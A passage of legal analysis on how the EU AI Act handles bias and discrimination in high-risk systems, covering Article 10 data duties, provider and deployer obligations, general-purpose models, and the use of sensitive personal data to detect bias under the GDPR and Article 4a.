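Point (f) requires providers to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They have to take particular care where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when the retail chain sends its new hiring decisions back to the firm for retraining.

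The Act does not define bias, which causes difficulty. Deman notes that the word means a departure from rational judgement in psychology and a systematic error in statistics, and that each meaning calls for different remedies. Meding suspects that the legislators meant something fairly technical, concerned with how diverse the training data are. On this view, the firm could stop checking for bias once it found enough women and ethnic minorities in its data.

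Recital 67 supports a broader reading. According to the recital, biases can be "inherent in underlying data sets", especially historical ones, and can "perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination". That description fits the chain's hiring record even if the record contains as many women as men. It probably also fits accurate data about an unequal world, such as past salaries that reflect the gender pay gap. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret unclear provisions, so the broader reading seems better.

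Point (g) requires a provider that finds a bias to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" it. The firm could ask independent assessors to re-rate a sample of old applications without seeing the chain's decisions. It could also collect CVs from other universities, give more weight to existing CVs from underrepresented groups, or remove a feature such as membership of a women's association. These measures must also comply with equality law. If the firm added points to every woman's score, a rejected man might have a claim for direct discrimination.

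Point (g) does not require the provider to eliminate bias, and Kgomosotho stresses that the Act does not require AI systems to be unbiased. The Act also does not specify how much bias may remain, leaving that largely to technical standards.

### Representative, complete and free of errors

Article 10(3) requires the data themselves to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The phrase "to the best extent possible" seems to apply only to completeness and errors. If so, a firm that trained a hiring tool on hardly any CVs from older applicants could not excuse the gap merely by saying that it had no better data. It would have to find more data or sell the tool for a narrower purpose.

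Deman points out that the Act does not explain what "sufficiently" means. The Act does indicate whom the data should represent, since it requires statistical properties appropriate for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For the CV tool, these are the chain's future applicants. If the chain is about to open shops in cities with larger ethnic minorities, data that match its past applicants perfectly may still be unsuitable.

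A data set can also match the population yet contain too few people from some group to reveal a problem. Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 45% of women, and the provider checks for a difference using a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the test would miss this gap about 39% of the time. With 1,800 men and 200 women, a sample that matches an applicant pool that is 10% women, it would miss the gap about 73% of the time. To examine the data properly under point (f), the provider would need extra records from women.

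The number of applicants a model accepts also affects how likely the test is to miss a gap. Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that with 1,800 men and 200 women, the chance of missing a gap of the same size is six percentage points lower if the employer accepts 780 applicants instead of 980. With 1,000 of each, accepting 700 instead of 900 changes that chance by only 0.8 points. They call for guidance on which tests providers should use and how often those tests may be wrong.

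Whether data contain errors can depend on what the provider claims they measure. Suppose the chain rejected an able woman because of her sex. The entry "no" would be correct in a column headed "hired" but wrong in one headed "suitable for management". Recital 67 says that labels should be free of errors, but Article 10(3) does not mention labels. A provider could therefore define its target narrowly and have an error-free data set full of prejudiced decisions. It would then have to rely on the examination under point (f) to find the prejudice.

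The phrase "to the best extent possible" does not specify how much money a provider has to spend. Having assessors rate ten years of applications again is possible but expensive, though most firms could afford it for a few hundred. The word "possible" sounds stricter than the reasonable cost that Hacker and colleagues consider under equality law, but a court would probably take some account of cost here too. The legislature clarified in Recital 67 that the requirement of completeness should not prevent the use of techniques that protect privacy.

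Article 10(3) does not mention consistency, validity, reliability or timeliness, which Deman notes are part of general frameworks for data quality. Timeliness matters for a tool trained on ten-year-old CVs, because jobs and career patterns change. A regulator could perhaps still treat outdated CVs as irrelevant, and the data preparation in Article 10(2)(c) includes updating.

The provider may combine several data sets to meet these requirements, so the firm could fill a gap with another employer's CVs. But if nearly all the ethnic minority applicants in the combined data came from an employer that hired a smaller share of its applicants, the model might learn to associate their backgrounds with rejection.

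Article 10(4) also requires data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. For example, if the firm sold its tool in another country, where parents take much longer leave, a model trained on the original CVs could treat an ordinary career break as unusual.

Under Article 3, the provider sets the intended purpose through its own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider could reduce its data duties by describing its product narrowly, but it could not then advertise the product for every kind of job. In the CV example, the chain later used the tool for warehouse jobs. Article 10(4) would not have required the firm to collect data on those jobs unless it had promoted the tool for them.

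### Predicting discrimination

Under point (f), providers must judge whether a bias is "likely to" lead to discrimination. Deman finds it unclear whether "likely" means certain or only probable. The ordinary meaning is "probable", and Kgomosotho reports that Meding favoured this reading in an earlier version of his paper. It remains unclear how probable the discrimination has to be.

Meding also argued there that, unlike the Act's definition of risk, point (f) takes no account of how severe the harm would be. If so, the duty covers a bias that is almost certain to deprive a group of a few interviews, but might not cover a rare fault that would leave a handful of disabled people without any income. The provider would still have to consider that fault under the Act's rules on risk management.

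In practice, a provider cannot know which biases are likely to cause harm until it looks for them. It therefore has to search broadly first, and the word "likely" matters mainly when the provider decides which findings to act on.

The phrase "discrimination prohibited under Union law" is more difficult. Deck and colleagues observe that the Act contains no clear standard of its own for inadmissible unequal treatment. Providers therefore have to apply existing equality law before there is a decision or a claimant, and in some cases before they have a customer.

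First, the provider has to work out whether EU law prohibits discrimination on the relevant ground in the relevant field. The four main directives cover disability in hiring, for example, but not in credit scoring. A bias that only one member state's law prohibits would not count as discrimination under EU law, though it could still fall under point (f) if it were likely to harm fundamental rights.

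Next, the provider has to estimate whether the system would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It can do this reasonably well if it has enough data and knows who belongs to the group.

Finally, for indirect discrimination, the provider would have to predict whether the deployer could justify the disadvantage. It usually cannot predict this, because the justification depends on the deployer's aims and alternatives, as with the bakery and the office that both select for punctuality. Fairness metrics do not solve this problem, because they can measure a disadvantage but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. Weerts and colleagues show that both these metrics and the reasoning of the Court of Justice often rest on unstated moral assumptions.

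A cautious provider might treat any substantial disadvantage as likely discrimination unless it knows of a justification that would hold for the system's intended purpose. It would then sometimes correct disparities that an employer could have justified, perhaps making the system less accurate. A less cautious provider might assume that its customers will be able to justify the disparities. An authority would find it hard to disprove that assumption before anyone had used the system, which is probably the duty's most serious practical weakness.

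### How the duty changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal already required providers to examine data "in view of possible biases". This duty did not specify which biases mattered, and nothing in the list expressly required providers to act on what they found. The proposal mentioned prohibited discrimination in its preamble but not in the provision on examining data.

According to the legislative summary on europeansources.info, the Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Each institution contributed some of the final wording.

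| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 text | Who proposed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which biases to look for | Any "possible biases" | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination | Council; the Parliament added fundamental rights and feedback loops |
| Action against biases | No express duty | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Parliament |
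| Representativeness | "Representative" | "Sufficiently representative" | Parliament |
| Errors and completeness | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, "to the best extent possible" | Council |
| Setting of use | Geographical, behavioural or functional | Also contextual | Parliament |
| Systems without model training | General data governance duty | Criteria apply to testing data only | Council |

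The Council mostly made the duties easier to meet. The original text required data sets to be complete and free of errors, which few providers could have achieved because hardly any large data set is both. The Council's changes to point (f) narrowed the search for bias but also gave it a legal purpose, by making clear to providers that discrimination was one of the things to look for.

Under the 2021 wording, the software firm could have found that the chain had underrated women, recorded this and trained the model anyway. Point (g), the Parliament's most important addition, rules this out. But the Parliament also weakened one requirement by changing "representative" to "sufficiently representative".

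The Council and the Parliament also differed over fundamental rights. The Council left them out of the duty to examine data, though Meding credits it with adding them to the Act's risk management rules in 2022. Without the Parliament's wording, a provider of a benefits system could have argued that it did not have to look for bias against disabled applicants.

### Does Article 10 cover only a system's inputs?

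Meding argues that points (f) and (g) concern the data used to develop a system. On a strict reading, the provider has to examine its training, validation and testing data and address biases in those data. The usual fairness metrics compare a model's results across groups, so they would not apply directly. Meding adds that methods for finding and correcting bias in the data themselves are less well developed.

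The wording largely supports this, since every paragraph of Article 10 is about data sets. The Act deals with biased outputs in a separate provision on systems that continue to learn after sale, which suggests that the legislature distinguished between biased data and biased outputs.

But a provider can hardly carry out the examination without looking at the model's results. In the career-break example, the effect on women's scores depended on which other features the model received. The firm could not have told from the data alone how large the disadvantage would be, so it could not have judged whether discrimination was likely. Testing data also exist to evaluate the trained system, and it would be odd to check that they are balanced and then ignore the test results. The Act's list of technical documentation, which Meding quotes, also includes the metrics that a provider uses to measure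 "potentially discriminatory impacts".

The best reading of Article 10 may be a middle one, under which a provider would have to look at a model's results to find out whether its data contain a harmful bias, but would have to act only on biases that come from the data. Meding's interpretation would then be too narrow about what a provider must examine, but largely right about which biases it must act on.

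The distinction matters for the earlier choice between model A, which was more accurate on average, and model B, which worked much better for the minority. If the training data were sound, Article 10 would not clearly require the provider to choose model B, though the Act's other rules might.

Meding also reports an argument that the Act tackles the root cause of bias by concentrating on inputs. This is convincing when the bias comes from prejudiced labels or missing groups, but much less so when it comes from a threshold that the deployer sets later.

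Deck and colleagues argue that the Act could shift responsibility for preventing discrimination to the design stage, whereas equality law deals with individual cases after someone has used a system. This could help a great deal because few victims complain, and it places a duty on the provider as well as the employer.

The word "shift" somewhat overstates the change, however, because the Act adds a responsibility while the employer remains liable under equality law. Deck and colleagues also recognise that developers cannot apply equality law until someone translates it into technical requirements, and they want democratically legitimate institutions to provide guidance. Until they do, providers will have to do much of the translating themselves.

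Kgomosotho is more sceptical and sees Article 10 as supporting equality law. In Kgomosotho's view, Article 10(2) imposes a procedural duty, which a provider fulfils by having appropriate practices that cover the eight points. A system that complies can still discriminate, because every data set reflects human choices and a model can find proxies even in good data.

The conclusion is sound and follows from the Act's structure, even without the claim that all data are biased. Article 10 does not define discrimination or give victims a remedy. But some parts of the article are less procedural than others. Article 10(3) requires the data to have certain qualities, so a provider that followed careful procedures but used an unrepresentative data set would still be in breach. Article 10(2)(g) also requires appropriate measures, and an authority could object to measures that plainly had no effect.

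Kgomosotho also describes equality law as stricter than the Act because it requires discriminatory effects to be eliminated or effectively mitigated. But this applies only to effects that equality law prohibits, and an employer is allowed to justify indirect discrimination. Article 10 can require a provider to look for a bias and reduce it before anyone knows whether a justification exists. The Act could therefore be more demanding for a provider whose customers turn out to have good reasons for a disparity.

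## What the Act requires of model design, testing and use

A provider can meet Article 10's requirements for data and still choose a model that works badly for a minority. The employer can then set a threshold that makes the disparity worse. The Act deals with these later choices in other articles, most of which refer to fundamental rights in general and do not mention bias or discrimination. The table follows the amended wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

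| Provision | Who has to act | What it says about bias or discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Provider | Nothing explicit; covers risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Provider | Mentions "potentially discriminatory impacts" and risks of discrimination |
| Article 13, instructions for use | Provider | Nothing explicit; covers performance for particular groups |
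| Article 14, human oversight | Provider, through design | Mentions only "automation bias", over-reliance on a machine |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Mentions "biased outputs" in feedback loops |
| Article 26, use of the system | Deployer | Nothing explicit |
| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Nothing explicit; covers harm to groups |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Nothing explicit |

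Official guidance has been slow to arrive. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties was to follow.

### Purposes that the Act prohibits or exempts

The first stage of the lifecycle is defining the problem, and Article 5 rules out some purposes altogether. Several of its prohibitions bear on discrimination. Nobody may sell or use a system that:

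- infers individuals' race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as images of their faces
- infers emotions from such data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- scores people on their social behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated context
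- exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in a harmful way

These prohibitions are narrow, but they apply whether or not the system treats any group worse than another. The first does not cover systems that infer sex, age or disability, or models that infer ethnic origin from a postcode. An ordinary CV-sorting tool does not breach any of them, no matter how biased it is.

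Article 6(3) exempts some systems with uses listed in Annex III from being classified as high-risk. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet a condition such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a tool that ranks applicants would remain high-risk. But a vendor might claim it for software that copies qualifications from CVs into a table, even though such software could harm applicants with foreign degrees by recording their qualifications incorrectly. The vendor initially decides whether the exemption applies, but it has to document its reasoning and register the system.

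### Risk management

Article 9 sets the Act's broadest duty on design. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them and take measures against them. They must repeat this process throughout the system's life, drawing on information from its actual use. Because non-discrimination is a fundamental right, Meding reads Article 9 as indirectly requiring providers to look for discrimination.

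This duty applies to every design choice, even if the data are sound. In the earlier example, model A was more accurate on average, but model B worked much better for the minority. Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Model B is feasible, because the provider has already built it. The provider could point to model A's higher average accuracy, and Article 9(4) allows it to balance the Act's requirements against each other. Still, an average gain of 1.5 percentage points looks like a weak reason to choose a model that is wrong about 40% of the minority.

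Article 9 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The software firm in the CV example would therefore have to consider that a chain of shops might also fill warehouse jobs with a tool designed to screen applicants for management jobs, even if Article 10 did not require the firm to collect data on warehouse applicants.

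The article concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. It partly covers the employer's choice of threshold, because the provider could make the software show how each possible threshold would affect men and women. It mostly does not cover the risk that recruiters will give a second look only to low-scoring men.

The other limit is that Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged acceptable" but sets no standard for that judgement, which the provider makes first. The provider also has to test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. But none of these metrics has to compare groups. A provider could measure average accuracy, note a possible risk to minorities, declare it acceptable and maintain that it had complied.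 An authority would have a reasonable case against that provider if a better model was available, but it would have to rely on the general words "fundamental rights" instead of an explicit rule on unequal performance.

### Documents and instructions

Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation under Article 11 must contain, is more specific. The provider has to describe what the system is "designed to optimise for" and explain its key design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people deployers will use it on. The firm in the CV example would have to write that its tool optimises for resemblance to past hires. It would also have to record the tool's accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable sources of discrimination and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements.

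The documentation must include the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, along with signed and dated test reports. This wording presupposes that the provider measured such impacts, but Annex IV does not specify which metrics to use, which groups to compare or what result is good enough. Annex IV also requires this information only "as applicable" to the system. A provider that ran no comparison between groups might argue that it had nothing to report, although this would be hard to defend for a hiring tool.

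For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions for a hiring tool. One question is what the system's target is, how the system computes it and why the provider chose it. An honest answer could have exposed the CV firm's first mistake. A conscientious provider could draw this much from the provisions, but the questions are the researchers' own, and a provider could probably comply after asking itself far fewer.

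The firm could describe a poor target accurately and keep using it, just as it could with the assumptions it records under Article 10. Documentation helps mainly by creating evidence of what the provider knew, which the provider must keep available to authorities for ten years after the sale.

The deployer receives less information than the authorities do. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights. They must also give its performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". If the instructions showed that a tool was less accurate for ethnic minority applicants, the deployer could choose another tool or review those applications more carefully.

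The words "when appropriate" give the provider some discretion over whether to report on groups and which ones to include. It might report figures for women and for older people but none for older women. Correct figures can also mislead if they hold for only one threshold. A higher threshold can widen the gap between men and women, so a provider that reported pass rates only for a low threshold could leave customers who use a higher one unaware of the larger gap.

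Meding argues that Article 13(1), which requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, does not itself oblige providers to use fairness metrics. Even if it did, they would only have to report the results. This seems right, so a duty to reduce a disparity has to come from elsewhere in the Act.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a recruiter might see a low score and stop reading the CV. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

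Oversight of this kind can correct individual mistakes, such as a low score caused by a badly scanned CV. It is less suited to discovering discrimination, because a recruiter who handles one application at a time cannot see that applicants with career breaks receive lower scores on average. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which arguably requires comparing results across many applicants, but the article does not mention differences between groups.

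Overseers also have prejudices. Someone who can override any score could override low scores only for men, and Article 14 contains no safeguard against this. It also does not require evidence that human review improves the decisions. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, than about hiring, credit and benefits, where one reviewer is enough. Two people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, though the law may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

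### Accuracy and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions. It does not require that level for every group. The provider of model A could declare an accuracy of 91.5% without breaching the article's wording. Only other provisions would require it to disclose the much lower figure for the minority.

The article is more specific about feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives. In an invented example of how a loop can worsen an old bias, a benefits agency can check 1,000 claims a year. Half its claimants are immigrants, and 10% of each group's claims contain an error. In the past, inspectors checked 600 claims by immigrants and 400 by other people.

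1. Inspectors find errors in 10% of the claims they check, which gives 60 errors by immigrants and 40 by others.
2. The system learns from the number of recorded errors, so it rates immigrants as the greater risk.
3. Because of these ratings, the agency moves 100 checks from other claimants to immigrants.
4. The next year, inspectors find 70 errors by immigrants and 30 by others. The system learns from these figures, and the agency moves another 100 checks.

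By the fourth year, inspectors are checking 900 claims by immigrants and 100 by others. The records for that year contain nine times as many errors by immigrants as by others, even though immigrants are no more likely to make them. If the agency instead divided its checks in proportion to the errors found the year before, the split would stay at 600 to 400, so the bias would neither grow nor disappear.

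The provider could break this loop by calculating errors per check, which would show the same 10% for both groups, or by having the agency check some claims at random. Loops in hiring are harder to break, because a company does not find out how well rejected applicants would have performed.

For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Meding points out that this is the Act's only direct rule on biased outputs and finds it unclear why the Act does not regulate inputs and outputs consistently.

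Article 10 partly makes up for the restriction of Article 15(4) to systems that continue to learn. If a provider periodically trains a new version on the agency's records, it is unclear whether Article 15(4) applies, but the provider must examine the new training data under Article 10. There is a clearer gap for a model that never changes but affects people's circumstances. A bank's scoring model might reject someone who then cannot build up a record of repaying loans, and so scores badly again the next year. Article 15(4) does not apply to such a model, and the provider examined its training data before the first rejection.

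### What deployers have to do

Deployers must use a system according to its instructions. Under Article 26(4), they must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The term "representative" fits awkwardly here, because input data often concern one person at a time. The duty might prevent the retail chain from feeding in CVs in a language that the firm did not build the tool to handle, but it would not require the chain to check whether the resulting scores disadvantage anyone.

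Article 26 does not regulate the threshold directly either, but if the provider's instructions set an upper limit for it, or tell customers to compare the pass rates of men and women, the chain has to follow those instructions. The provider can therefore use its instructions to extend the Act's reach into the workplace, though a provider competing for customers may prefer to keep them vague.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover unlawful discrimination. But an employer that reported discrimination in its own hiring would supply evidence against itself. It would also have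 to notice the discrimination first, and Article 26 does not expressly require it to compare groups.

Article 26(11) is more helpful to applicants because it requires users of high-risk systems on the Annex III list to tell people when the systems help to make decisions about them. An applicant who does not know that an employer used such a system has little reason to suspect that it discriminated. Employers must also inform their workers and workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

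### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most uses in Annex III, and to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The article's wording plainly includes some private parties, although Meding writes that private parties need not carry out an assessment. The retail chain is exempt because it is a private employer, but a public hospital that recruited staff with the same tool would have to carry out the assessment.

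The deployer has to describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them and its arrangements for human oversight. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. No other assessment covers the actual place of use before the first decision. The hospital knows its applicants and the jobs it needs to fill, but the provider may not.

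The main weakness of the Article 27 assessment is that the deployer does not have to test anything. It can rely on the provider's information and, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment or one by the provider, so gaps in the provider's work can carry over into the deployer's assessment. Article 27 also requires the deployer to describe the measures it will take if a risk materialises, but does not expressly require it to reduce the risk beforehand. The hospital could identify a likely disadvantage for older applicants, promise to handle complaints and start using the tool, although equality law would still apply to the results.

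The quality of these assessments may depend heavily on the official questionnaire that deployers have to submit to the authority. The European Commission has released a draft for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers would have to do considerably more work if the questionnaire required selection rates by group than if it required only a list of the groups.

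### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to have a written plan for monitoring a system, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The CV firm, for example, could obtain the tool's scores and the chain's hiring decisions every few months and compare them by sex and age. The firm would use any new findings in its risk management process under Article 9, and would have to correct the tool if it no longer complied.

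The provider depends on its customers for much of this information. The monitoring system must use relevant data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". Neither provision expressly entitles the provider to a full record of who applied, who passed and who got the job. A provider could therefore monitor crashes, complaints and average accuracy without learning that one customer's threshold excluded most older applicants.

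The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have three months before their duties begin to apply.

### Systems built on general-purpose models

All these duties are easier for a provider that trained its own model. Many firms instead build on another company's general-purpose model, and the Act has separate rules for the developers of such models.

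Article 53 requires these developers to prepare technical documentation, which national authorities and the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can request. Annex XI specifies the contents, including how the developer obtained and selected its data and its "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". The annex requires the developer to describe these methods, but not to search for any particular bias, report what it found or remove it.

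A firm that builds a hiring tool on the model receives much less documentation under Annex XII. It covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated the data, but not the developer's methods for detecting bias. Developers also have to publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release their models under open licences and make the parameters and certain technical details public are exempt from both sets of documentation, unless their models pose systemic risks.

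The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for that last category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. This duty might apply if many employers used the same model and it consistently underrated one ethnic group, but Article 55 does not mention discrimination.

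Punzi and colleagues examine what this means for a hiring tool that uses another company's language model without further training. The tool extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. A human recruiter then chooses from the shortlist. The tool's provider must comply with the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but only authorities receive the information it would need about the model's training and design choices.

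Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its supplier, but this is only a partial remedy. A small software firm has little bargaining power against a large model developer, and Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary contract terms that might help. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form, but they find that the form has largely the same limits as the two annexes.

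In their checklist, the Article 10 questions about design choices and the origin of data cover only testing data, because the tool's provider does no training. If this interpretation is correct, no company has to examine the language model's training data for biases that matter in hiring. The model's developer has to document whatever general methods it used, and the tool's provider has to examine the CVs it uses to test the finished product.

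A provider can still find discrimination despite this gap. Punzi and colleagues suggest giving the model varied applicant profiles, removing details from CVs to see how the scores change, and comparing scores across groups. None of these tests requires access to the training data. They can show that a tool marks down women with career breaks, but not why. The provider could respond by changing its instructions to the model, withholding some details from it or switching to another model. Test results may become outdated when the developer updates the model.

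The legal part of their argument is strong because it follows directly from the two annexes. It is less certain how much the missing information hampers providers in practice. Several authors work for a bank, which would benefit if model developers disclosed more, and the team has not yet tested its checklist with users.

An employer might also use a general chatbot, rather than a specialist vendor's product, to rank its applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and this probably applies to such an employer. The chatbot's developer would normally have to supply documentation and access for testing, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for risk management,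 bias testing and technical documentation, with no right under Article 25 to the developer's help.

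## Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias

To find out whether a credit model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a lender has to compare approval rates by ethnic origin. It normally has no record of its customers' ethnic origin, and EU privacy law makes it hard to create one.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The ban covers data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting and storing data. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma for developers, who should check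 their systems for discrimination involving data they generally may not collect.

Consent is one of the GDPR's ten exceptions, but it rarely helps in hiring. Data protection authorities consider that job applicants cannot consent freely, because the employer has so much more power. Another exception covers reasons of substantial public interest. The survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) suggested that this might cover correcting bias. However, the exception requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot rely on it just by deciding that its bias check serves the public.

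According to *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), the United Kingdom provided that basis by creating an exception for combating discrimination, and a Dutch minister wrote in 2020 that the government intended to allow such processing in specific cases. In 2023, Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception for this purpose, and the AI Act now contains one.

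### Special categories and protected characteristics

The GDPR's special categories only partly match the characteristics that equality law protects.

| Characteristic | Protected by the EU's equality directives | Special category under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes, at work | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, at work | Yes |
| Disability | Yes, at work | Usually, as health data |
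| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes, at work | No |
| Trade union membership | No, though some national laws protect it | Yes |

A provider can therefore compare results for men and women, or for older and younger people, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. This may lead providers to test more thoroughly for sex and age than for ethnic origin or disability, even where the larger disparities are ethnic. Intersectional discrimination is also harder to find, because a provider that wants to know how its system treats women from an ethnic minority needs sensitive data on ethnic origin.

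Some information is hard to classify. Country of birth, for example, is not on the GDPR's list, but it often reveals ethnic origin, so a lender cannot safely assume that the ban does not cover it.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to six conditions. Recital 70, which Punzi and colleagues quote, described this as "a matter of substantial public interest", echoing the GDPR's exception. Meding cites Article 10(5) as evidence that the Act gives providers rights as well as burdens.

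The permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias was already narrow in the draft Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that only providers of high-risk systems could use it, so it was not available to an employer that wanted to know whether its threshold excluded an ethnic minority.

In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The first paragraph of Article 4a still allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under the same conditions. The second paragraph extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

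The amendment sets no separate start date for Article 4a. The article belongs to Chapter I, which has applied since February 2025, so under the Act's wording it took effect when the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Recital 9 instead refers to the date the Act itself began to apply, which probably means 2 August 2026. Under either reading, companies can already use the permission.

The amendment postponed the duties in Chapter III, which included Article 10(5). If the permission to use sensitive data had stayed in that chapter, it would have been delayed too. According to Recital 9, providers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for those duties. Providers of hiring and credit systems may therefore already use sensitive data to check for bias, but the Act will not require the check until December 2027.

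### The six conditions

Under Article 4a(1), the processing must be strictly necessary and must also meet all six conditions.

**(a) Other data would not be enough to find and correct the bias effectively.** The provider must first consider alternatives, including anonymised data and synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones). Because of the word "effectively", it need not use an alternative that would miss the bias. Ruohonen notes that if anonymised or synthetic data suffice, the GDPR does not apply, because neither is personal data. This is a little too simple for synthetic data, which can reproduce details about real people from the records they imitate.

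**(b) Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data.** These include pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. A lender would probably need a separate database that its marketing department and live credit model could not access.

**(c) Only authorised people have access.** The provider must control and document access, and anyone with access must have a duty of confidentiality. Ruohonen expects this to be difficult because many professional software engineers lack security knowledge.

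**(d) No other party receives or sees the data.** In one of Ruohonen's scenarios, a European software team breaks this condition by sharing sensitive data with overseas researchers who specialise in removing bias. It is less clear whether a provider may use a cloud company or hire an auditor. The GDPR does not treat a contractor that processes data on a company's behalf as a "third party", but Article 4a uses the term "other parties". A strict reading of that term would make the permission almost useless to small firms that store all their data with a cloud company.

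**(e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.** It must delete them earlier if their retention period ends first. Ruohonen sees a problem because developers often retrain models after launch, which may bring the bias back. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) records that the Commission's 2021 draft also covered bias "monitoring". Article 4a mentions only detection and correction. A provider could argue that it has not corrected a bias until it has watched the new version for some months. If it could extend that argument indefinitely, the requirement to delete the data after correction would have no effect.

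**(f)** The provider's GDPR records must explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have achieved the same aim. A data protection authority can examine this reasoning later.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* criticised the draft for giving no guidance on how to judge necessity, and warned that providers might use their discretion at the expense of data protection. Because fines for breaking the GDPR or the Act can be severe, uncertainty could also lead a cautious provider to collect no sensitive data at all, and it would then probably miss any ethnic disparity.

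The duty to examine data for bias may in effect require some providers to process sensitive personal data, although Article 4a(1) says only that they "may" do so. Without that data, a provider may have no way to find a likely ethnic bias. The Act does not say this explicitly, and some providers will probably cite privacy as a reason for not looking for bias.

### Deployers and other systems

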